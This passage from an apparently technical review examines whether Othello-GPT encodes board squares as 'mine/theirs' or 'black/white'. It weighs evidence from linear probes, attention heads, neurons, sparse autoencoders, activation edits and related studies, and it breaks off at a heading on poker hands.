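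Positions where a player must pass need separate treatment. If black is due to move but can't, the network has to predict white's move, but a program replaying the game may still list black as the player to move. Cao and colleagues skip these positions when they classify illegal moves, because the board code there accepts moves that capture discs for the opponent.

A third pattern would appear if the network computed ownership by counting moves without accounting for the pass. It would then label a disc "mine" whenever an even number of moves separated the coming move from the one that last placed or captured the disc. This rule would fail only for discs last placed or captured before the pass.

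For example, suppose that black should play move 45 but has no legal move, so white plays it instead. Black then plays move 46 and white plays move 47. The network now has to predict black's move 48:

| Last move to place or capture the disc | By player to move (c·p) | By move number (c·q) | By counting back from move 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's move 43 | mine | theirs | theirs |
| White's move 44 | theirs | mine | mine |
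| Black's move 46 | mine | theirs | mine |
| White's move 47 | theirs | mine | theirs |

If the probe's answers matched the player to move on all discs, the network would have had to infer the pass, which its input does not mark. It could do this only by computing the board at that point in the game and determining that the player due to move had no legal move. This would be good evidence that "mine" correctly describes the code and that the researcher's turn sign matches something the network has computed.

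If the answers matched the move number on all discs, the network would encode every disc's colour, but with a sign that alternates with each move. The code would still be linear, and Garg's comparison would change little. But "mine" would be the wrong name for it, and Nanda's argument that the network represents the board from the side of the player to move would be much weaker. Later layers would also have to correct the sign after a pass, since the network's moves are nearly always legal.

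The counting pattern would mean that the network had not yet registered the pass. It is unlikely to last into the layers that choose the move, because the older discs would have the wrong owners and many predicted moves would then be illegal. It is quite plausible in the early layers, which have access to the move number from the beginning but can't detect a pass until the network has worked out enough of the board.

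The test would therefore be worth running after every layer. If the early layers showed the counting pattern and the later ones matched the player to move, the network would have reversed its codes for the older discs, but only in games where a pass made this necessary. Reversing a sign on that condition is an exclusive or, so the network would be performing the same kind of operation that the objection attributes to the researcher.

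## How the network computes, reads and responds to side

The decoding results do not show whether Othello-GPT ever computes the exclusive or that relates colour to side, or whether it uses the side code that probes find. Researchers have to study the network's components to find out. If side is the network's own variable, some components should write each disc's ownership as mine or theirs, and later components should respond to it in the same way whichever player is to move.

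### Attention heads that follow one player

Nanda and colleagues found that, in the first layer, attention heads 4 and 7 attend only to "my" past moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend only to "yours". Each head alternates between even-numbered and odd-numbered moves as the game goes on, so it tracks either the player to move or the opponent, rather than black or white.

Hazineh and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in their separate eight-layer network, and also in a network with only one layer. They give these shares for the larger network, in per cent:

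| Layer | "Mine" heads | "Theirs" heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 78.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.4 |

Attention of this kind can produce side labels without producing colours first. Suppose that nobody has passed, and let r(s) be +1 if move s is odd-numbered and −1 if it is even-numbered. Then r(s) is the original colour of the disc placed at move s, and r(t) is the turn sign when the network predicts move t. A head could then work as follows:

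1. It gives each earlier move a score by multiplying numbers from the current position with numbers from the earlier one. If both sets of numbers contain the parity of the move, the score can be β·r(t)·r(s), which is β for the moves of the player to move and −β for the opponent's.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If β is large, the n moves by the player to move get a weight of about 1/n each, and the opponent's moves get almost none.
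3. For every move, the head adds a vector that depends only on the square, multiplied by the weight. If the vector for A4 points along the "mine" direction for A4, a disc that the player to move put there gets the label "mine".
4. Another head, with a negative β, does the same for the opponent's moves and writes "theirs".

If black placed a disc at move 7, the "theirs" head supplies its label when the network predicts move 12, and the "mine" head supplies it when the network predicts move 13, so the network never needs a direction that means "black".

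The product r(t)·r(s) is the turn sign times the disc's original colour, the same multiplication Nanda applied to the labels. A head that alternates in this way has to compare the two parities, even if it doesn't use this exact formula. So the network computes an exclusive or itself, at least to work out who placed each disc.

A head could collect black's discs by always attending to odd-numbered moves, without comparing anything. The alternating heads are therefore fairly good evidence that the network doesn't work out placements in colour and convert them later.

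However, an attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, not what it writes. For empty squares, Nanda and colleagues checked both. They compared what the first-layer heads write for each move with the probe's "empty" direction and found an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 squares, so the heads write something close to "not empty". They don't report the same comparison for "mine" and "theirs", which would be easy to make and would test step 3 directly.

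The heads' output should also get weaker as a game goes on, because each move's weight is about 1/n. Nanda raises this problem for the empty squares and suggests that the first MLP might restore a constant strength. The MLP might do the same for side.

### What attention leaves unexplained

Attending to one player's moves shows who placed each disc, but captures depend on combinations of moves, which a weighted average of separate moves can't detect. A side probe after the first layer is already right on about 91% of squares, compared with the 81% placement floor that Garg measured. Something in the first layer therefore removes about half of the error that captures create, and the MLP is the obvious candidate.

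A component that works out which discs each move captures would be difficult for the network to implement, according to a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the 2024 report by Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager. The component would need its own finished results for earlier moves, but a transformer can't update the board move by move, so the component would have to work from partly finished boards.

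Lin and colleagues think the network uses many rough local rules to compute whether a cell is mine or theirs. The companion note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the first two layers push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess because the disc on A4 may have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, and all three would then belong to the player who has just moved.

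Neither the conditions nor the result of this rule refers to a colour. A version written in colours would have to push the three squares towards black after black's moves and towards white after white's. The rule is sometimes wrong because its conditions don't include who owns B4 and C4. Lin and colleagues found that the network still reaches the right answer in those cases, but needs more layers to do so.

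The network could also have a more general method. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposed rules for how the MLPs compute captures, tested them and found that they were wrong. Maar takes this as mild evidence against the idea that the network uses many interpretable rules, though the test covered only a very specific set of rules.

Maar also describes a "Previous Color Circuit", in which the attention layers copy each disc's owner from earlier positions. Maar presents this as a rough approximation, but it suggests another use for the "mine" and "theirs" heads. A side label copied from an odd number of moves back has the wrong sign, so a head that copied across both even and odd distances would add labels that cancel. A head that follows only one player's moves copies across only even or only odd distances, so its weights can give every copied label the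 right sign. If the network stored colours instead, the heads would not have to keep the two players' moves apart.

This would explain why the third and fourth layers in the table consist almost entirely of such heads, even though the first layer can already compute who placed what. Hazineh and colleagues also noticed that the early heads attend to moves from the whole game and the later ones mostly to recent moves. We would expect this pattern if later layers copied recent boards and corrected them, but nobody has shown that the heads' weights have the signs this account requires.

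The correction is simpler for side than for colour. Let f be 1 on each square that a move captures, let d be 1 on the square where the player puts the new disc, and let both be 0 elsewhere. If m and c are the boards before the move and p is the turn sign of the player who makes it, the boards afterwards are

m(next) = −m − 2f − d

c(next) = c + 2p·f + p·d

The first formula is easier for a network built from weighted sums to compute, because it uses only the fixed multipliers −1 and −2, while the second requires multiplying f and d by the turn.

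Othello-GPT does encode f. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which squares the latest move had captured. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of captures found with the share of detections that are correct, rose from about 75% in the first column of the paper's table to 97% at x⁵. The researchers call this encoding unexpected, but under the first formula the network has a good use for f.

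### Neurons that respond to side

Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which gave Nanda the idea for the new label, is still the clearest example of a component that reads side. Nanda compared its input weights with the probe's directions for each square and found that they mostly match "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine". The probe's directions account for 64% of the neuron's input, so the neuron also reads something else.

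The neuron fires on both colourings of the pattern. A single neuron can't do this from colours and the turn, so an earlier part of the network must already have supplied the side labels. The weights alone can't show that the neuron reads side, because the probe came from black's turns, when "mine" and "black" are the same.

Nanda is cautious about this neuron, which he chose because it looked interesting. Its direct effect on the output greatly raises the score of C0 but also slightly raises that of D1, which is odd if the neuron fires when D1 is occupied. Almost all its high activations occur when the pattern is present, but its activation is negative in many other positions with the pattern. The pattern therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a strong response.

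Lin and colleagues looked for such neurons systematically. They listed the disc patterns that make a move legal and found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of these patterns for a single square, with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards.

That threshold says a good deal about the choice of label, although Lin and colleagues don't use it for this purpose. Suppose that a neuron detected its pattern perfectly on black's turns and never fired on white's. It would miss half of the cases, so its F1 score could be at most

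2 · 1 · ½ / (1 + ½) = ⅔

If the 60,000 boards include similar numbers of each player's turns, all 610 neurons must respond to the same side pattern on both players' turns.

Single-square neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns that Lin and colleagues count. That total seems to include patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can move. If so, the neurons detect about 81% of the 960 patterns for the other squares.

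When Lin and colleagues switched off the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average. Switching off the pattern neurons in the last layer raised it by 15%, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the network give every legal move the same probability.

### Fitting rules to every neuron

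Singh and colleagues automated this kind of search in 2025. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, which predicts how active the neuron will be from a series of yes-or-no tests on a position. The tests could check whether a square is mine, theirs or empty, which move came last, and which discs it captured. Each tree could use at most four tests in a row, and the training data came from 6,000 games.

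In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons, or fixed them at their average activity, the network's predictions were much less accurate.

They also tested particular rules. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. They then compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Over the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the chosen pattern and 0.76% of the others. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but in most positions the network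 still gives the move some probability without them, so other components must contribute.

Singh and colleagues did not try colour labels as an alternative, so their result doesn't directly compare colour with side. But the trees' accuracy does show that, for a given side board, the activity of the 913 neurons can't depend heavily on whose turn it is. A tree's input doesn't include this information, and four questions are too few to infer it by counting discs. If a neuron fired on a side pattern only when black was to move, the tree's best prediction for that pattern would be half the neuron's full activity. The tree could then explain at most 50% of the variance, well short of 70%.

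Some of these neurons may not depend on side either. Emptiness, the latest move and the captured squares are the same under both labellings, so a neuron that responded only to those would fit equally well with colour. Repeating the analysis with colours, and then with colours plus the turn, would show how many of the 913 neurons distinguish side from colour. The trees should be deeper when colours and the turn are used, because a three-square pattern takes three questions in terms of side but four in terms of colour, including one about whose turn it is.

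Othello-GPT doesn't get all its moves from a board encoded as mine versus theirs. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it sometimes reaches the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes read all 64 squares correctly. This happens more often towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal. Lin and colleagues describe "clock neurons" that respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges tend to become legal late. These findings limit how much of the network's behaviour side can explain, but they don't favour colour over side.

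### Features found without labels

The neuron studies still describe the board in terms chosen by a researcher. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features without providing labels first. As Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, they approximate each activation vector x by a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

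Here the d's are directions that the autoencoder learns, b is a constant vector, and the f's measure how strongly each feature is present. The f's can't be negative, and training keeps most of them at zero. This method doesn't multiply anything by the turn sign, so a feature that fired for "D1 mine" on both players' turns would be good evidence that the label didn't create the result.

A sparse autoencoder would remove the researcher's choice of target, but it would still favour linear codes. In the usual design, each feature f is a weighted sum of the activations, set to zero when negative. If the network stores side, such a feature could fire for "mine", or for "mine when black is to move", but not for all black discs and no white ones, for the same reason that a linear colour probe fails.

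*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) credits earlier studies by Quaisley, by Aizi, and by Girit and Rezaei with finding sparse features linked to board states and moves in Othello-GPT. However, Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert_AIZI in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board state features.

Linear probes can read the side of almost every disc, so the low count probably reflects a weakness of the autoencoder more than a lack of this information in the network. The reason may be that the autoencoder's training penalises having many features active at once. An average position has 34 discs, so a separate feature for the owner of each would keep 34 features active.

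Researchers also use labels again when they interpret the features. Reporting that an autoencoder found 9 of 180 features requires a list of 180 to compare against, presumably three labels for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. If a list contains only "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a feature for "black" counts as a failure. Labels can affect the choice of layer too. Karvonen and colleagues trained their autoencoders on chess and Othello networks after the sixth layer because linear probes were accurate there, and Cao and colleagues chose layer 5 of Othello-GPT for the same reason. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* studies how the codes for different squares relate, but it also starts from labels for the current player and the opponent.

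A neutral way to score the features would be to correlate each one with both the colour and the side of every square and report both correlations. On balanced data, a feature for "mine" would correlate with side and hardly at all with colour. No such comparison seems to have been published for Othello-GPT.

### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used no board labels. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, on Othello moves and tested whether the models arrive at similar activations. For a pair of models, they learned a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to the other's and measured the cosine similarity after mapping.

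Yuan and Søgaard fitted the map between models in two ways. The first used matching positions from 1,000 games. The second used no matching pairs. Instead, they trained a separate network to tell which model a vector came from, and adjusted the map until that network could no longer tell. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs of models, and they conclude that this is stronger evidence that the models had learned the board than probes had provided.

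If one network stored side and another stored colour, no linear map could turn the first code into the second, because the two differ by an exclusive or. High similarity under this method is therefore a sign that the networks use the same kind of code. It doesn't show which kind, since two networks that both stored colour would match just as well.

Even the weaker conclusion is doubtful, because networks can resemble each other in many ways unrelated to ownership. They might all encode the move number, the latest move and the empty squares, and their last layers have to produce similar predictions. The similarity table also lacks a comparison with untrained networks, which would show how much of the match comes from the method itself.

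The models Yuan and Søgaard used in that table were trained on 20,000 games and chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time on computer-generated games. They still reached similarities of 72% to 97% on those games, so a high similarity is weak evidence of how well a model tracks captures.

### What edits can decide

Editing the activations shows whether the later layers respond to the code that a probe has found. Nanda and colleagues repeated the 2022 editing test on 1,000 positions. In each, they chose a disc to change, edited the activations, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. If the board had N legal moves, they took the top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out:

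| Edit | Average errors, changing a disc's owner | Average errors, removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Based on the nonlinear colour probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction from the linear side probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The side edit is much simpler than the 2022 method because it only adds one vector at each layer. Both methods work very well, so Othello-GPT uses the information they change.

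These interventions can't show whether that information is colour or side. At any one position, the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from "theirs" to "mine" also changes its colour. If Nanda was right about what the nonlinear colour probe computes, it already takes the turn into account. To make a disc black, following it would push the activations towards "mine" on black's turns and towards "theirs" on white's, so the two edits may change the activations in nearly the same way. The 0.02 difference between the two methods is no reason to prefer one label over the other.

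Nanda's first experiments can't show whether the same vector, with the same sign, works on both players' turns. He measured how far the activations lay along a square's direction and flipped the sign of that number, sometimes also scaling it up. Flipping works whether "mine" is positive or negative, so these edits tested the direction but not which sign means "mine". They were also case studies, and some worked only after he changed the layer or the scale.

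The later edits do use a fixed sign, since Nanda and colleagues always add the "mine" vector to make a disc "mine". They don't report separate results for black's and white's turns, but their overall average is only 0.10 errors. If the vector worked on one player's turns but pushed the wrong way on the other's, leaving about 2.7 errors there, the average could be that low only if the second player's turns made up at most 4% of the test positions. Unless the test set was that lopsided, the same vector and sign work for both players.

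Hazineh and colleagues provide a weaker check. They plotted how well their edits worked by layer and by number of moves played. If an edit worked for only one player, its success should alternate between high and low from one move to the next. They report that edits work best in the middle layers and early in the game, and they mention no alternation, though they averaged over only 50 games.

The captured squares provide a test that doesn't depend on the new label. A disc has been captured or not whether one thinks in colours or sides, so nobody had to multiply these labels by the turn. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "captured" direction for one disc and checked whether the network now predicted moves as if that disc had not changed hands. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. If the edit had worked perfectly on one player's turns and done nothing on the other's, the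 average would have been about 0.84, assuming equal numbers of both. So this direction also seems to work on both players' turns, although undoing a capture makes the disc white on one player's turns and black on the other's.

Edits to the side code would also work on both turns if later layers converted side back to colour before applying the rules. Changing only the turn component could help to detect this conversion, and the expected results are:

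| Hypothetical network | Adding the same "mine" vector on both turns | Reversing only the turn component |
|---|---|---|
| Stores side and applies one rule | works on both | predicted moves stay the same |
| Stores side, converts to colour, and uses the turn component again to choose the player's rule | works on both | predicted moves stay the same, but the converted colours reverse |
| Stores side, converts to colour, and identifies the player in some other way | works on both | predicts the opponent's legal moves |
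| Stores colour | works on one, wrong way on the other | predicts the opponent's legal moves |

In the second row, reversing the turn swaps all the converted colours and also swaps the player whose rule applies, and by the symmetry of Othello the two changes cancel. Unchanged moves alone would therefore not show that the network works directly with side. One would also have to check the neurons in between. Neuron 1393 and the other pattern neurons should stay equally active if they read side, while any neuron that reads a converted colour should change its activity.

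Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The edit would have to come after the "mine" and "theirs" heads have run, because they depend on which moves belong to which player. Reversing the turn earlier might make them attend to the wrong moves or copy labels with the wrong sign, and the resulting errors would look like evidence for colour. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, such heads are common up to layer 6, but edits to the board have no visible effect in the last two layers, so the usable range may be only a layer or so wide.

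## Other targets and other models as test cases

Othello-GPT is a favourable case for a re-chosen label because the side label has a short rule, the probe transfers between turns once its outputs are swapped, and single neurons respond to what the probe decodes. Other networks and labels pass only some of these tests, so they help show how much evidence each test provides.

### Linear readouts from untrained networks

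A linear probe can read a simple variable almost perfectly from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew pairs of random numbers between −1 and 1, turned each pair into 256 cosine values with random frequencies, and fed those to a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost exactly.

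This problem differs from the one with a label like "blue". The two numbers are about as simple as a label can be, and the researchers fixed them in advance. We learn almost nothing from the result because the network computes so many random functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this. The sufficient number of random features grows with the number of variables and with the square of a measure of how complicated those variables are in terms of the features. Othello's captures seem complicated in this sense, since even nonlinear probes did badly on Li and colleagues' random Othello network.

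Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to run alongside a probe:

- *Reverse predictivity* measures how well a linear function of the labels predicts the activations. If z is the list of labels and h the activation vector, it is 1 − E|h − Wz − b|² / E|h − E[h]|², with the best possible W and b. Suppose that 64 labels each have their own coordinate in a vector of 512, and the other 448 coordinates vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe then reads the labels perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 64/512, or 12.5%.
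- *Spectral concentration* takes the directions in which the activations vary most, as many as there are independent labels, and rescales them to equal variance. It is the average share of each direction's variance that the labels predict linearly.
- *Generalisation outside the training range* tests the probe under conditions that its training data did not include.

Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling, because r labels can't account for more variance than the r directions with the most variance. Dividing reverse predictivity by this ceiling makes different networks easier to compare.

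In the simulation, the random network's reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2. A network of width 1,024 that had learned to output the two numbers scored 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalised large weights. Linear probes on all three networks were essentially perfect. The other two diagnostics separated the networks less well at this width. The random network's spectral concentration reached 0.71, and its probe generalised almost as well as the trained networks' probes.

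Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on generated scenes with people and animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, compared with 33% for the same model with random weights (66% with a better-tuned probe). But the position labels predicted only 18% of the variance in DINOv3's activations, compared with 2% in the random model's. When the researchers trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random model. DINOv3 has clearly learned something about position, but position is a small part of what it encodes.

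### Running the diagnostics on colour and side

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying their diagnostics to board-state probes, but nobody seems to have published results for Othello-GPT. All three diagnostics could be run with existing data.

Reverse predictivity would be the most useful test. It would predict the residual stream from the 64 side labels and then from the 64 colour labels, including which squares are occupied each time. Both regressions have the same ceiling, so their scores are directly comparable. On balanced data, if the network had only a side code, the side labels would explain a good deal of variance and the colour labels almost none beyond occupancy. If it also had a weak colour code, the colour labels would explain a share proportional to that code's squared length. This regression could measure a colour component of about 5%, which Nanda's transfer test couldn't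 exclude.

Spectral concentration would show whether the board accounts for the network's leading directions. A low score wouldn't be evidence against side, since later layers can read a low-variance direction by giving it large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures underestimate the importance of such directions.

Nanda has already run a test of the third kind by training a probe on black's turns and testing it on white's. One could also train on the first 30 moves of each game and test on the rest.

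None of the diagnostics protects against a label taken from the activations. If a researcher uses the network's r leading directions as the labels, a linear probe recovers them perfectly, reverse predictivity equals its ceiling, spectral concentration is 1, and the probe works under any new conditions because the labels change with the activations. As with "blue", this would also hold for a random network, so the diagnostics can't replace a rule for which labels to allow.

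### When a variable and its product are both linear

The side probe's success is informative partly because the linear colour probe fails. In large language models, both corresponding probes may succeed.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained "not". He read the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, at the final full stop. Linear probes could read who was speaking, whether the statement contained "not", and the exclusive or of those two features. A language model has no obvious use for that combination. Marks got similar results with other pairs of features, including whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana".

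As with colour and turn, a weighted sum of two balanced features can predict their exclusive or with at most 75% accuracy, so only higher scores suggest that the network has a separate direction for the combination. Marks's probes were close to perfect, but after he shuffled the model's weights, the probe for speaker and negation no longer scored above 75%. This makes it unlikely that the direction comes from random features alone.

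Follow-up results in the replies are mixed. One commenter used a different model with product reviews and got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the combination, though they had low confidence in the result. Another tested the much smaller Pythia-70m and found scores above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. The original dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements for activations of 5,120 numbers. Some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, apparently because the training and test statements were not independent. Marks repeated the experiment on 10,000 other inputs, mainly to check that the small dataset caused the low scores.

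One explanation in the replies is interference. If some attention heads help to compute both features, the network may encode one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can use this small, systematic difference to read the exclusive or of the two features, even if the network never uses that combination. Another explanation is that networks compute many combinations early because some may be useful later. Marks and a commenter do not settle which explanation is right, but they largely agree that the unhelpful combinations are probably much weaker than the original features.

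How well a probe transfers depends on the strength of the combination. If the combination is as strong as the original feature, a probe trained while the other feature is constant will fail about half the time once the other feature changes. This happens with a network that stores colour and side equally strongly. Marks's probe for truth transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Truth multiplied by negation therefore seems to be a stronger direction than truth multiplied by speaker.

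Two such labels in LLaMA-2-13B could easily both be linear, so checking for linearity might not be enough to choose between them. Choosing would require comparing their strengths and finding out which one later layers use.

Othello-GPT seems to be a counterexample to the strongest version of Marks's claim, that models linearly represent the exclusive or of any two features they represent linearly. Linear probes can read side and turn, and colour is the exclusive or of the two, but the pooled linear colour probe gets only about 53 to 62% of discs right. Interference could still explain why Li and colleagues' probe reached 62% instead of 50%.

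### Othello without captures

A linear side probe can also score perfectly on a network that doesn't use side. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of transformer on standard Othello and on three simplified games. Two of the three let a player place a disc anywhere next to one of their own, and discs never change owner in two of the three.

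They trained linear side probes on the networks and on the raw move lists. They report each probe's skill, which is 0 if it does no better than guessing each square's most common content and 1 if it makes no mistakes. They also tried to change one disc's owner by editing the activations, and scored the result with an index that runs from −1, when the predicted moves match the old board, to +1, when they match the new one.

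| Rules | Probe skill, move list | Probe skill, network | Edit index, linear probe | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, captures | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no captures | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no captures | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

(The inverse map is a second editing method, which sets the activations from a whole board.)

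In the last game, players fill the same checkerboard pattern every time, so each square always gets the same colour. Write a for a square's fixed colour. When the square is occupied, its side label is

m = a·p

Because a never changes, a probe can label every disc's owner correctly from whether the square is occupied and whose turn it is, even if the network stores no owner for any disc. A colour probe would need only which squares are occupied. Both labels are simple and linear, yet neither describes a variable that the network uses. Linear side probes score 1.000 even on a randomly initialised network, and every attempt to edit a disc's owner fails.

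The standard game comes out much better for side. The move list gives a stricter floor than the one Garg used, because a weighted sum of all past moves can pick up rough signs of a capture, such as recent moves by the opponent nearby. The skill scores can be put straight into Garg's formula:

U = (0.975 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) ≈ 0.88

The network's probe makes 88% fewer errors than a linear readout of the moves would, close to the 92% that Garg found above the placement floor.

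The third row of the table shows that whether a label is a linear function of the input depends on how we write the move list as well as on the label. A weighted sum can find the side of the player who placed a disc if we number moves backwards from the latest move, but not, as before, if we number them forwards from the start of the game. The probe on the raw moves reached 0.988 for side, so it presumably had access to something like backward numbering. Othello-GPT's position vectors number moves forwards.

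### Setting a network from a side board

The inverse map provides evidence about whether later layers convert side back into colour. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network to predict the activations from the mine, theirs and empty labels of all 64 squares. To edit the board, they replaced the whole vector at one layer and position with the map's output for the changed board. The remaining layers then mostly predicted the right moves for the new board.

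The map's input doesn't include whose turn it is. If the later layers needed the turn to convert sides into colours, a map from the side board alone would probably give them a blurred turn signal, and the edit should fail. Brodjian and colleagues also report that the later layers compute the legal moves without using earlier positions, so those layers probably don't recover the turn from there. This is fairly good evidence that a side board is enough for them.

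This argument has two gaps. First, whose turn it is can usually be worked out from the number of discs on the board, because that number depends on how many moves have been made. The map could in principle have learned this, though working out whether a count is odd or even is awkward for a network with only 128 hidden units. Running a linear turn probe on the map's output would address this gap. Second, all the test edits came after 20 moves, when black is to move unless somebody has passed. Repeating the edits after 21 moves would address this.

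### Comparing labels by their edits

Brodjian and colleagues compared two sets of labels in Rayworld, a simulated world with two moving discs, but they didn't test colour labels in Othello. Rayworld's observer sees the discs through a fan of rays, and each ray shows only the brightness of the nearest disc it hits. One set of labels gives the discs' coordinates and velocities, while the other puts positions that look the same to the observer in the same bin.

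With eight rays, linear probes read both kinds of label well, with a skill of 0.886 for the continuous labels and 0.935 for the bins. The difference between the labels was clearer in the edits. Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe gave an edit index of −0.07 with the continuous labels and +0.46 with the bins. With five rays, the edit indices were −0.10 and +0.60. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer possible answers, since evenly spaced bins also helped with eight rays, though less than the bins based on appearance.

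So edits can distinguish labels whose probes are almost equally accurate. They would be less informative about colour and side, since the linear colour probe can't decode the discs and edits based on the nonlinear colour probe already work well.

Brodjian and colleagues use causal states to explain when edits work. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Two histories share a causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. Othello's rules are symmetric under colour exchange, so a position and its colour-swapped version, with the other player to move, share a causal state. The two positions have the same side board (mine/theirs) but different colour boards (black/white), which seems to favour side over colour.

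However, both positions in such a pair have the same number of discs, so both can occur only if passes have disturbed the turn order in one of them. In games without passes, the side board and the colour board group histories in the same way, because the number of discs determines whose turn it is. A causal state also specifies which histories to group together, but not how a network should encode the groups. Causal states therefore give the side labels a small advantage after passes and otherwise favour neither set of labels.

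### One list of moves, two boards

The side label also depends on the capture rules. *MetaOthello* trained networks on mixtures of games in which the same moves can lead to different boards. In a variant called NoMidFlip, players may move on the same squares as in standard Othello, but a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. After the same moves, a disc could be "mine" under one game's rules and "theirs" under the other's.

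The network trained on both standard Othello and NoMidFlip uses nearly the same directions for both boards. The two games' probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and edits with one game's probe worked almost as well on the other game. The probes differed most on squares where the two games often disagree. By the eighth layer, a square's chance of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in how much its probes differed.

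The network also encodes which game is being played. Pushing the activations after the fifth layer towards NoMidFlip made the network choose more NoMidFlip moves, but hardly changed how well probes could read the NoMidFlip board. The board and the choice of rules therefore seem to be partly separate variables.

The labels for these boards agree on most squares, so a high average probe score can't show which board the network is using. One has to score the probes on the squares where the labels disagree, just as one needs passed turns to distinguish a code that follows the player from one that follows the move number. A second variant, DelFlank, which removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, gives a clearer answer. Long lists of moves that are legal in both games are extremely rare in DelFlank training data. On such lists, the standard probe was about 99% accurate and the DelFlank probe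 about 67%, so the network mostly used the standard board.

These results support the idea that networks can reuse a mine/theirs code across different rules. They aren't evidence for that code over a black/white one, since the comparisons use only mine/theirs labels. The vocabulary also includes a pass token. If every pass appears in the move sequence, the two players always alternate, and we can't tell from these networks whether "mine" depends on whose turn it is or on the move number.

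### Squares and occupants

A set of linear probes treats each combination of a square and an occupant as a separate direction, 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tries to describe them with fewer parts. The probe has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each occupant ("current player", "opponent" or "empty"). It turns the activations h into a matrix B(h) and gives each combination the score

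score = rᵀ B(h) f

The probe reaches 99% accuracy using 52 numbers per square and 2 per occupant. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same number of weights gives only 85% accuracy. Two numbers per occupant are the minimum for high accuracy. Of the two main directions among the occupant vectors, one separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates the current player from the opponent, so all 64 squares can share the same distinction between "mine" and "theirs".

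High accuracy alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT is organised this way, because the same kind of probe also reached 99% on artificial activations made by summing unrelated random vectors, one for each combination of square and occupant. The square vectors are better evidence. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 24% for artificial activations built from the same boards. Some of the geometry therefore comes from Othello-GPT and not just from the tendency of neighbouring discs to match.

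This describes the side code more compactly but is not an alternative to it. The matrix B(h) is linear in the activations, so once training has fixed r and f, every score is a weighted sum of the activations. A probe of this kind would therefore fail on colour for the same reason as any other linear probe. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that Othello-GPT itself represents the board as a tensor product.

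### Poker hands

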